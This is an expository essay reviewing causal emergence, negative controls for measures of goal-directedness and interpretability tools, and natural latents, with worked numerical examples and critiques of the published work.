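Here H is entropy, measured in bits. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that fixing the weights works for the same reason as a randomised trial. Because the experimenter sets them, the score depends only on how the system responds, not on which states it usually visits.

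One of Hoel's examples has four states. Each of the first three leads to one of those three at random, and the fourth always leads to itself.

In the detailed description, the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time. All four states are equally likely to come next, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Setting one of the first three states leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and setting the fourth leaves none. The average is 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

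In the coarse-grained description, the first three states become a single merged state. The experimenter sets the system to the merged state by picking one of the three at random. The merged state always leads to itself, and the fourth state always leads to itself. Setting each of them half the time gives an EI of 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The coarse-grained description scores 0.19 bits more than the fine-grained one, so the system counts as causally emergent.

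### Matching the weights

The two calculations describe different experiments, because the experimenter puts the system in the fourth state a quarter of the time in the first and half the time in the second. Running the second experiment on the detailed states means choosing each of the first three with probability 1/6 and the fourth with probability 1/2. The next state then has an entropy of 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remain on average once the current state is known, so the detailed score is also 1 bit. The scores also tie if the coarse-grained calculation uses the first experiment's weights, 3/4 for the group of three states and 1/4 for the fourth.

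| Weights on the four states | Detailed score | Weights on the merged and fourth states | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |

The theory compares the detailed score in the first row with the merged score in the second. Within a row, the merged score can't be higher than the detailed one in any system, because the detailed states determine the merged states and so contain all their information. Merging usually loses some information, but it loses none here because the first three states have identical effects.

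The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a version of this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017). Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

The theory already included changing the weights in 2016. Hoel compares a system to a noisy communication channel. Claude Shannon had shown that how much information a channel carries depends on how often the sender uses each input, and defined its capacity as the most it can carry under the best choice of these weights. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, which equal weights on the detailed states don't reach. Merging the first three states changes the weights, or "warps" them in Hoel's term, so that they reach it. Causal emergence is impossible in a system symmetric enough that equal weights are already the best choice.

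So the extra 0.19 bits measure how far equal weights on four states fall short of the best weights. Hoel argues that the weights need not come from an experimenter, because a system's surroundings may push it into some states more often than others. But a modeler who measured these frequencies could use them as weights at both levels, and the advantage would disappear again.

Leaving states out of a model also changes the weights. In another of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead to any of the eight at random, and each of the other two always leads to itself. The EI is 0.63 bits, but it rises to 1 bit if the modeler leaves out the six random states. Hoel counts this as causal emergence too, although the smaller model can't describe what happens in three-quarters of the system's states.

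### Agreement across measures of causation

If causal emergence came only from the weights in one score, other measures of causal strength shouldn't show it. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, tested a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Some were based on the work of David Hume, Ellery Eells, Patrick Suppes, Patricia Cheng, David Lewis and Judea Pearl.

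Comolatti and Hoel's main test system has 16 states in two groups of eight, and every step takes it from one group to the other. When each group is merged into a single state, the system therefore alternates between two states with certainty. Comolatti and Hoel varied how random the detailed steps were and how often different states led to the same target, neither of which affects the merged system. They also tried three ways of weighting the states: equally, by how often the system visits them in the long run, and equally among only those states close to the current one.

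Every measure except average EI with the long-run weights gave a higher value at the merged level in at least some conditions, most clearly when the detailed steps were noisy. The long-run weights match across the two levels, so merging can't raise that score. The published version of the study, *Consilience in Causation* (2025), adds networks of noisy logic gates, where most of the measures again showed causal emergence. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, takes the agreement among measures as a sign that the concept applies broadly.

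The measures come from different researchers, but many are built from the same two probabilities. Let p be the probability of an effect given its cause, and q its probability given some other cause. Three of the measures are:

- Eells: p − q
- Lewis: (p − q)/p
- Cheng: (p − q)/(1 − q)

Under certain assumptions, Pearl's three measures reduce to exactly these. Comolatti and Hoel think such rediscoveries are a reason to trust the measures. But formulas that share a numerator will agree on many systems whether or not they capture causation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

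In the four-state system, all three formulas score the merged state's step to itself higher than the step from the first state to the second. For the merged step, p is 1 and q is 0, so all three give 1. For the detailed step with equal weights, p is 1/3 and q is 2/9, and the formulas give 0.11, 0.33 and 0.14. The matched weights raise these values to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.23, still well below 1.

So these measures pass the test that EI failed, but for a reason that has little to do with causation. The detailed calculation uses the probability that the system will land in one particular state, while the merged calculation uses the probability that it will land in any of three. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, Hoel similarly describes the advantage of higher levels as stronger conditional probabilities between coarse variables. Comolatti and Hoel varied the weights but always compared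 a narrow target with a broad one.

The choice of measures also favoured agreement. *Consilience in Causation* leaves out most measures based on information flow because they depend on how varied the system's starting states are. It also suggests that one measure it did test, which flips single bits and counts the changes, may not be a proper measure of causation, partly because it has no explicit basis in the shared probabilities and partly because it behaves least like the others. Both decisions may be justified, but setting aside the measures that differ most makes the agreement among the rest less surprising.

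### What it means to set a merged state

*Causal Emergence* (Eberhardt and Lee, 2022) questions whether experiments on merged states are well defined. Hoel's definition averages over the detailed states, which is harmless in the four-state system because the three merged states have the same effects. But the 2016 theory also allows the modeler to merge states with different effects.

Suppose instead that the first state always leads to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth, which still leads to itself. If the modeler merges the first three, the effect of setting the system to the merged state depends on which of them the experimenter uses. Only the third moves to the fourth in one step. Averaging over the three gives a 1/3 probability of reaching the fourth state, but that number depends as much on how the experimenter chooses among them as on the system. As one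 of the paper's reviewers explained, causal models assume that a cause has the same effect however it is brought about, and an ambiguous intervention seems to violate this assumption.

Eberhardt and Lee's second criticism is that the result can depend on the order in which a modeler simplifies. In the same chain, a modeler might merge the first three states and record only every second step. Merging first gives a 1/3 probability of leaving the merged state at each step, or 5/9 over two steps. If the modeler skips steps first, the second and third states both lead to the fourth, so averaging over the three merged states gives 2/3. In the original four-state system, the order makes no difference.

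They trace these problems to Hoel's averaging and to the equal weights, which come from outside the system. Another reviewer agreed that the equal weights are arbitrary and that much of the theory depends on them, but saw nothing wrong with using them to study a mechanism rather than its actual activity. The reviewer also doubted that ambiguity would often produce high scores. If two causes have opposite effects, as HDL and LDL cholesterol might, merging them should weaken the causal relationship and lower the score.

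### Dividing by the number of states

Hoel's 2025 version of the theory responds to both kinds of criticism. It excludes misleading merges by starting the system in every possible state and comparing the detailed and merged predictions over the next five steps. It discards any coarse-graining whose predictions differ at all from the detailed ones, which rules out the merged chain.

Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level, arguing that otherwise someone testing a light switch would have to weight its positions by the number of atoms in each. But that argument applies only to deriving the merged weights from the detailed ones. Deriving the detailed weights from the merged ones, as with 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, keeps the switch's two positions equally likely.

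Hoel also argues that the new theory no longer needs equal weights to detect emergence. In its information-based form, the new score is the old one divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states in the description. The detailed description of the four-state system now scores 0.81/2 = 0.41, and the merged one scores 1/1 = 1. The theory adds up the gains along a path of successive merges. Merging two of the three random states raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding the third raises it to 1, for a total gain of 0.59. With the matched weights, the detailed score is 1/2 = 0.5, so merging still raises the score by 0.5.

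The merged description now keeps its advantage in the test, but only because of the division. With matched weights, both descriptions carry 1 bit, and the detailed one scores half as much because it lists four states instead of two. The table applies the scores to four systems that all become the same two-state process when the modeler merges states with identical effects. The merged description scores 1 on both measures for all four.

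| Detailed system | EI (bits) | 2025 score, equal weights | 2025 score, matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states that lead to themselves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three random states and one fixed | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Seven random states and one fixed | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Two groups of four random states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Hoel uses a system like the last one to argue for the new score. The system has an obvious two-state structure, but it shows no causal emergence under the old theory because both levels score 1 bit. Under the new theory, the gain is 0.67. However, a modeler could produce the same gain by starting with two fixed states and recording each as four versions with identical effects, with the version chosen at random. This resembles the problem with duplicate moves in MEG. The gain is informative only if the detailed states differ in a way that matters independently of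 the calculation, such as being physically distinct.

Another drawback of dividing by log₂ n, which Hoel pointed out in 2016, is that the score no longer reflects the number of states. A switch that turns a bulb on and off has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial that sets another bulb to any of 256 brightness levels has an EI of 8 bits. Hoel considered this a crucial causal difference, but the 2025 score is 1 for both. Hoel notes that a modeler can put the size term back when choosing a single level to work with.

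According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, later versions of the theory by other researchers require both a high merged score and merged states that predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy. In the four-state system, someone who knows only that the system is in the merged state can guess its current detailed state correctly one time in three. The modeler must also decide whether that is accurate enough. However, knowing the current detailed state wouldn't help predict the next one.

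### A structure that needs no weights

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks whether what EI detects is really causal or emergent. Whatever the answer, the four-state system stays among the first three states forever if it starts in one of them, and stays in the fourth if it starts there. Anyone who knows which of these two groups it is in can therefore predict its future group with certainty.

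A modeler can look for such structure without choosing any weights, by testing whether all the states in each group have the same probability of moving to any given group. Six of the 15 ways to group the four states pass, including the trivial ones that keep every state separate or merge them all. Any grouping that puts the fourth state with only one or two of the others fails. Of the six that pass, only the split between the first three states and the fourth has more than one group and no randomness. These results don't depend on how often the modeler sets each detailed state, because the test uses only the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

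Hoel objects that passing such a test shows only that a coarse-graining is a valid summary, and doesn't measure what it adds to the system's causal workings. That is true, and the test doesn't measure how much better the two-state description is. The available values for the gain are 0.19 bits, zero, or 0.59 on the 2025 scale, depending on the weights and on whether the modeler divides by log₂ n.

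## Negative controls: thermostats, random policies and physical devices

Most of the checks so far keep the system fixed and change how the modeler describes it. A negative control instead applies the same measure to a system that is known, or at least agreed, to lack the property. If the result is positive anyway, the measure's positive results on other systems are weaker evidence that they have the property.

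### The dead salmon

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes a 2009 experiment in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling. Software tested each voxel, a small block of the scan, for a change in signal while a photograph was on display. At a threshold of p < 0.001, it found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

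The cause was the number of tests. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them should pass that threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections for multiple tests, no active voxels remained, even at lenient settings. In the five journals they checked, about 25% to 40% of the brain-imaging studies from 2008 did not use such a correction.

A negative control needs a positive control beside it, a case in which the property is known to be present, because software that never reports any activity would also find nothing in a dead salmon. For the salmon scan, the positive control could be a living person looking at the same photographs. Bennett and colleagues similarly warn that the best-known correction, Bonferroni's, can be strict enough to remove real effects.

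### Physical devices

Orseau and colleagues tested their agent-or-device program on both kinds of case. In one run, the triangle moves in circles for 25 steps, and in another it moves straight and turns whenever it meets a wall. The table compares these runs with a random run and two runs in which the triangle heads for a balloon. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, and the last column gives the tipping-point prior.

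| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Prior odds needed to reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 18.0 | 37.5 | 290 million to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 110 billion to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for an agent |
| Straight to magenta | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for a device |
| Slow route to blue | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for a device |

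The program gets all five right. For the wall-following run, the paper's posterior implies a lead of about 17.2 nats, but the likelihoods it reports give 25.5. On the circling run, the agent explanation does worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which would give a log loss of 25 ln 4 = 34.7 nats.

The wall-following run is the more interesting control because people might mistake the triangle for an agent. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". Their program couldn't attribute that goal to the triangle, because the only goals it considered were the four balloons. Adding the goal of avoiding walls probably wouldn't change the classification, though. In an open square, every move avoids a wall, so the goal predicts almost nothing, while the rule "go straight until you meet a wall, then turn" predicts every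 move.

Orseau and colleagues make the same argument informally about a falling stone, an example they take from Dennett. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. But this control depends on which goals the modeler allows. Physicists can also derive the parabola from the principle of least action, by which the stone takes the path that minimises the action, a quantity calculated from its kinetic and potential energy. If the modeler allows minimising the action as a goal, that goal predicts the stone's path perfectly.

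The program also failed on one positive control, a triangle that changed balloons halfway. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only permanent goals, the program favoured the device explanation for this triangle. Testing only circling and wall-following triangles would not have revealed this fault, because a bias towards devices makes those controls easier to pass.

### Random at every step

A "random policy" can be a system that chooses at random at every step, or one that always follows a single rule drawn at random once. These two systems test a measure in very different ways.

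Orseau and colleagues tested a random policy by having the triangle make 100 random moves. The device explanation led by only 2.5 nats, which gives a 92% probability of a device with even prior odds. It led because a device can give all four moves a probability of one quarter everywhere, which describes the triangle exactly, while an agent must make errors at a single fixed rate. To look random, an agent would need an error rate of 3/4 in squares where one move is best and 1/2 in squares where two moves tie. Orseau and colleagues report that the best compromise was around 0.6.

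Neither explanation is good, since uniform guessing would have a log loss of 100 ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is lower than either's. If the modeler adds "moves at random" as a third explanation and gives all three equal priors, the posterior probability of "moves at random" is about 95%. The control therefore reveals a weakness in the program, which has to choose between two explanations even when both are poor.

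MEG is designed to pass this control. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores exactly zero, since nothing predicts it better than a uniform guess. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is never negative, because a uniform guess is always among the predictors, and that it is at most the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions.

They also checked how the score changes as a policy becomes more random, using CliffWorld policies that each err at a fixed rate. With the task's own reward, the score fell from 2.4 at an error rate of 0.1 to 0.04 at 0.6, and stayed at or below 0.008 from 0.7 onwards. With the best utility function their network could find, it fell from 26.1 to 1.0 over the same range, then levelled off at about 0.1. They did not test a fully random policy, which would have shown whether the computed score reaches zero, as the theorem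 requires.

The same scores work less well as a positive control. Policies that made no errors in CliffWorld scored between 16.8 and 37.8 under the task's reward, depending on the width of the goal, so a 10% error rate removes most of the score. This is probably because MEG's predictors give low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. A policy that errs at a fixed rate is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour, and MEG counts stepping off the cliff as strong evidence that the policy isn't pursuing the goal.

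The theorem also assumes that the modeler knows the policy. If the modeler has only a record of behaviour, MEG can give a random policy a positive score. Suppose a mouse decides by coin flip in each of ten trials. It has an 11% chance of choosing the cheese at least eight times or at most twice, and either result gives a score of 0.19 or more per trial. Now suppose the modeler also records twenty lamps, each lighting up at random on one side or the other, and tests following each lamp as a possible goal. The chance that at least one goal scores 0.19 or more is about 90%. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score computed from a record as an unbiased estimate. But here the true score is zero, and the estimate is never negative and often positive, so it is too high on average.

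One remedy is to shuffle the mouse's moves among the trials, which breaks any link between the moves and the lamps, and search again for the best goal in each shuffled record. If the real record scores higher than all 20 shuffled records, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

### Random once, then fixed

Suppose instead that the mouse sees one of ten coloured lamps in each trial. The experimenter has tossed a coin for each colour to decide whether the mouse should go left or right, and has trained it to follow the results. The table of colours and directions is arbitrary, but the mouse always goes the same way for a given colour.

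If goals can refer only to the side where the mouse ends up, most of these tables score close to zero. For example, a table with seven lefts and three rights scores 0.08. If goals can refer to both the side and the colour, each of the 1,024 possible tables has a matching goal, such as "be on the left when the lamp is red, on the right when it is green", and so on for all ten colours. Every table then gets the maximum score of 0.69, so the score carries no information about the mouse under this goal class.

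Leaving the mouse's moves out of the target variables doesn't prevent this, because the side where it ends up reveals them. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. A modeler can also test for the problem by drawing many rules at random, scoring each with the same goal class, and checking whether the real system outscores most of them.

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera built a measure around this comparison in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions. For half of the environments, they drew rewards at random and computed the best policy, and for the other half, they drew a fixed policy at random. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. A policy's goal-directedness is the classifier's probability that it was computed from rewards, divided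 by the probability that it was drawn at random.

The most useful feature was whether a policy stays in one state forever. In these environments, every state has at least one action that leads back to the same state. A random policy often picks that action, while an optimal policy stays only where the reward is worth it. Policies with higher scores also tended to pass through states with more exits. Adding more features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04. The classifier failed at the harder task of distinguishing policies optimal for rewards in a few states from those optimal for rewards in every state.

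These results depend on the structure of the environment. Xu and Rivera also tried environments in which each action leads to a random mixture of states. They drew 10,000 reward functions and computed the optimal policy for each, and no policy came up more than about three times. Drawing 10,000 policies at random from the roughly one million possible would give much the same result. The optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a random policy in such an environment is about as likely as any other to be optimal for some reward function. There is therefore nothing for a classifier to learn, and a random policy is no longer a negative control for this measure.

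Xu and Rivera then trained classifiers on policies from a standard 500-state test environment in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. As a negative control, they took competent policies and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The ratings also didn't change when the researchers swapped actions throughout each policy while keeping the taxi still wherever it had been still before. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often the taxi stays where it is.

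### Thermostats

A thermostat is a simple device with no thoughts about warmth, but Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case between device and agent, which makes it an unclear negative control. They note that Dennett calls it the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it as a device, and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes it as an agent. Both descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the odds of agent versus device should stay close to the prior odds.

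A measure can therefore classify a thermostat as either an agent or a device without failing the test. The result shows where the measure draws the line between them. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and the thermostat heats it only then. For the goal of keeping the room close to the setting, the thermostat's MEG is 0.69 per decision, the same as for a mouse that always reaches the cheese. It scores this high because MEG compares the goal's predictions with those of a coin flip, which predicts a thermostat very badly. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a simple rule instead, so the thermostat stays near the middle of their scale.

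The intentional stance can also suit a system that only reacts to its input. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network can play well without looking ahead at possible moves, so in that sense it only reacts to the board. A description of it as a device would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Using reactive systems as negative controls would wrongly penalize a measure that classifies this network as an agent.

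A broken thermostat is closer to a clean negative. Abel and colleagues describe one that always sets the room to 20° and point out that we can still say its goal is a room at 20°. Suppose a dial asks for 20° or 15° equally often. A working thermostat follows the dial, while the broken one ignores it. The MEG scores are:

| Goal | Working thermostat | Broken thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Match the dial | 0.69 | 0 |
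| Room at 20° | 0 | 0.69 |

If the modeler allows both goals and takes the higher score, the two thermostats score the same and the measure no longer detects the fault. The pair is more useful than either thermostat alone because people can agree that the working one is more goal-directed even if they disagree about whether it is an agent.

Abel and colleagues also recall a classic problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. This problem does not affect a measure based on prediction. An agent indifferent to every outcome could do anything, so the best forecast is a uniform guess, and the MEG for that goal is zero.

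### Goals that are out of reach

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard propose three negative controls that they think pose problems for MEG. In the first, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

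MacDermott and colleagues had already proved the opposite, that a system scores zero if nothing it does can affect the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the highest-entropy policy at that level is the uniform one, so the only prediction is a uniform guess. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but zero is the bottom of the scale and means that the goal does not help predict behaviour.

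The example works better as a positive control. Suppose the mouse searches every corner for cheese that the experimenter has secretly removed. It seems to want cheese, but its score for getting cheese is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure should separate having a goal from being able to reach it, and MEG doesn't do so within a single environment. To detect the goal, the experimenter has to put the cheese back in some trials or include variables for what the mouse expects to find.

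In their second case, a stone replaces the mouse. They concede that the theorem may already cover this case, and it does if the modeler correctly records that the stone has no choices. But suppose the modeler lists left, right and staying put as options, and treats the stone as always choosing to stay. The stone then scores ln 3 = 1.10, the maximum, for the goal of remaining in the centre. It also scores 0.41 for cheese, because staying put reliably avoids it and MEG counts avoidance as goal-directedness. To prevent such scores, the modeler has to know what the system could have done, which is easy for a stone.

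In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the answer depends on how the modeler formalises the example. Their reason is that the theorem applies only when no arrow leads from the decision to the utility, and here the mouse's moves might lead to different states with equal utility. However, the proof requires only that every move give the same expected utility, so the score for ending up in the black hole is zero with or without the arrow. A mouse that always enters from the left could score 0.69 for the goal of entering from the left, which is reasonable because it can affect which side it enters from.

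None of the three cases succeeds as a counterexample to MEG. With a correct causal model, MEG passes all of them as negative controls.

### Randomised networks

Machine learning researchers use similar controls for tools meant to explain neural networks. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and redrew the maps. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, saliency maps can still look plausible after this change, even though the network has lost everything it learned in training.

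In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a different control for probes, small classifiers that try to read a property such as part of speech from a network's internal activity. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. They judged a probe by how much better it did on the real task than on this control task. Like the random lamp rules for goals, the random labels measure how much a flexible tool can fit without any help from the system.

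*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small test of an untrained copy of BERT, a language model, using 300 film reviews. A simple probe on the network's internal activity predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Random weights preserve some information about the words in a review, so the probe can still detect words like "awful". The untrained network is therefore a negative control for the claim that training taught BERT about sentiment, but not for the claim that BERT's activity contains information about sentiment, since the untrained network's activity contains it too.

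More recent work has applied this test to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for a recognisable concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of trained and untrained language models of many sizes. In many settings, the standard quality scores were similar for the two kinds of model. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores don't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found features the model computes with, and they recommend routine comparisons with randomised models.

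Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the sparse autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they set the dictionary items to random directions and kept them close to those directions throughout training. The restricted autoencoder did nearly as well as the normal one. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of its items, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few items, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model.

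A positive control tested how many features the tools could recover from artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features and the best found 43%. In an easier version with equally common features, one design found 99.9% of them and another found only 3 of the 3,200. This control is more informative than the comparisons with random baselines because it shows what the tools missed and which design missed least.

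A failed positive control can be hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to identify the task from a network's weights. The probe did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. But the networks had learned different tasks, so their weights contained that information in some form, and the probe could equally have been too weak to find it, as they partly acknowledge.

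A natural negative control for an agency measure is an untrained copy of the trained system, scored in the same environment. The copy is a better control than a random policy because it has the same inputs, actions and architecture and lacks only the training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists finer controls, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained version, each of which tests something different. It also calls passing these controls a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all outperform the randomised control.

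### Choosing the controls

Bennett and colleagues could be sure that their dead salmon wasn't thinking about the photographs. There is no comparable test for agency. Modelers choose controls by whether they seem to be agents, using stones and circling triangles as negative controls and mice as positive ones. A measure that passes has reproduced these intuitions, and if its designers adjusted it until it passed, the result is hardly evidence that it measures agency.

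When Xu and Rivera's taxi control failed, either the classifiers or the definition could have been at fault, because the damaged policies counted as incoherent under a definition of John Wentworth's. They tested the definition on a taxi policy during training and found that the policy fit it less well as training went on. That is a fair reason to doubt the control. But if a modeler can reject a control after the measure fails it, the control can never count against the measure, so the modeler should decide before the test what result would count as a failure.

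They also saw a problem with labelling policies by how each was produced. If the classifier learns to recognise policies trained in a certain way, calling its output goal-directedness assumes that this kind of training produces goal-directed policies, which is what they wanted to find out.

Some controls avoid most of the circularity because they depend on how the experimenter set up the case. If a coin decides the mouse's moves, those moves have no connection with the cheese, whatever anyone thinks about agency. The same is true of lamps that light up at random, shuffled records and outcomes that the system can't affect. These controls can show that a measure reports a connection between behaviour and a goal where none exists, but not whether a system with such a connection is an agent, which is the only disputed question about thermostats.

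## Natural latents: when two observers must share a variable

Most of the checks so far test particular options, so an untested option could still overturn the result. For one kind of abstraction, Wentworth and Lorell instead prove when an observer can be sure that another observer's model contains the same variable, without knowing what that model looks like.

Good predictions alone don't settle this, because two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a point popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Psychologists meet a version of the problem in factor analysis, which explains people's scores on several tests by a few unobserved factors, such as verbal ability. Peeters (2026) points out in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that the factors remain partly undetermined even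 when a researcher knows how many there are and has chosen how to rotate them.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, look at the same data, which has two parts, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, but each uses a different latent variable to explain why the parts are related.

A latent variable L *mediates* between the parts if they are independent given its value:

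P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

A variable R is *redundant* if each part alone determines it. In other words, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions. An observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region, so it is redundant. It also mediates, because collisions have scrambled everything else that the regions might have had in common. Both conditions hold to a very good approximation, but not exactly.

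Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. A complete list of the molecules in the first region mediates, but nobody could recover it from the second region. Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the exact temperature of one region still helps predict the other.

*Gács-Körner Common Information*, part of the documentation for the information theory software library dit, describes redundancy as a game. Each player sees one part of the data, and they must all write down the same symbol without communicating. A redundant variable is anything they can write that is certain to match across players.

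### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that if L mediates between the parts and R is redundant over them, then L determines R. Wentworth and Lorell explain that any information the two parts share must pass through L, and each part contains all the information in R, so all of R must pass through L. When both conditions hold exactly, the proof takes four steps.

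1. Fix a value of L. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, since each depends on only one part.
3. By redundancy, these two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So R has just one value for each value of L.

The proof still holds if L and R belong to different observers. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so any mediating variable that Bob uses determines it. For example, if Alice's variable is the temperature of a gas, Bob may describe the gas molecule by molecule, or with concepts Alice has never heard of, but the temperature is still a function of his mediating variable. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so they carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do.

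The converse also holds. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. A mediating variable that is also redundant is a natural latent, so only natural latents have this guarantee.

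This half of the argument relies on Bob being an odd observer whose only "concept" is a complete copy of half the data. If Bob had too little memory to store that copy, Alice might be able to guarantee more, so Wentworth and Lorell claim the converse only for the case where Bob has no further constraints.

### Allowing for errors

In practice both conditions have errors, which can be measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that the parts still carry about each other once the observer knows L. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about R that remains after the observer has seen only one part. The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows L can be about R:

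H(R | L) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The median is almost redundant, because it is nearly always the same in both batches.

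The exceptions are coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for about 6% of coins the second batch gives little information about which side won the first, and about one bit of uncertainty remains. The exact average over all coins is 0.058 bits. The mediation error is zero, so the bias must determine the first batch's winner to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own winner exactly, a more careful calculation halves the bound to 0.058.

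Carol's winning side illustrates the theorem, but it isn't a natural latent. By a rough calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winning side accounts for only 0.94 of them. The rest concerns how strongly the coin favours that side.

### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if the parts obey a strict rule and are otherwise independent. For example, suppose two dice always land both even or both odd, but are otherwise independent. Whether they are even or odd is then a natural latent, because either die reveals it and the dice are independent once it is known.

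*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses two older measures to show how demanding this is. Peter Gács and János Körner's measure, from 1973, is the amount of information that both observers can extract with certainty from their own parts. Aaron Wyner's, from 1975, is the smallest amount of information that a mediator can carry. The mutual information between the parts is always at least the first measure and at most the second. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. The table shows what happens when Alice sees a fair coin toss and Bob sees a copy of varying accuracy.

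| Bob's copy | Both can extract (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Simplest mediator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaced by a fresh toss 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

One percent noise barely changes the mutual information, but it leaves no information that both observers can extract with certainty. When Alice sees heads, Bob may have seen tails, so no informative symbol is sure to match. Alice's toss is still a good approximate natural latent, because it mediates exactly and, in the second row, Bob can recover it with an average uncertainty of only 0.045 bits.

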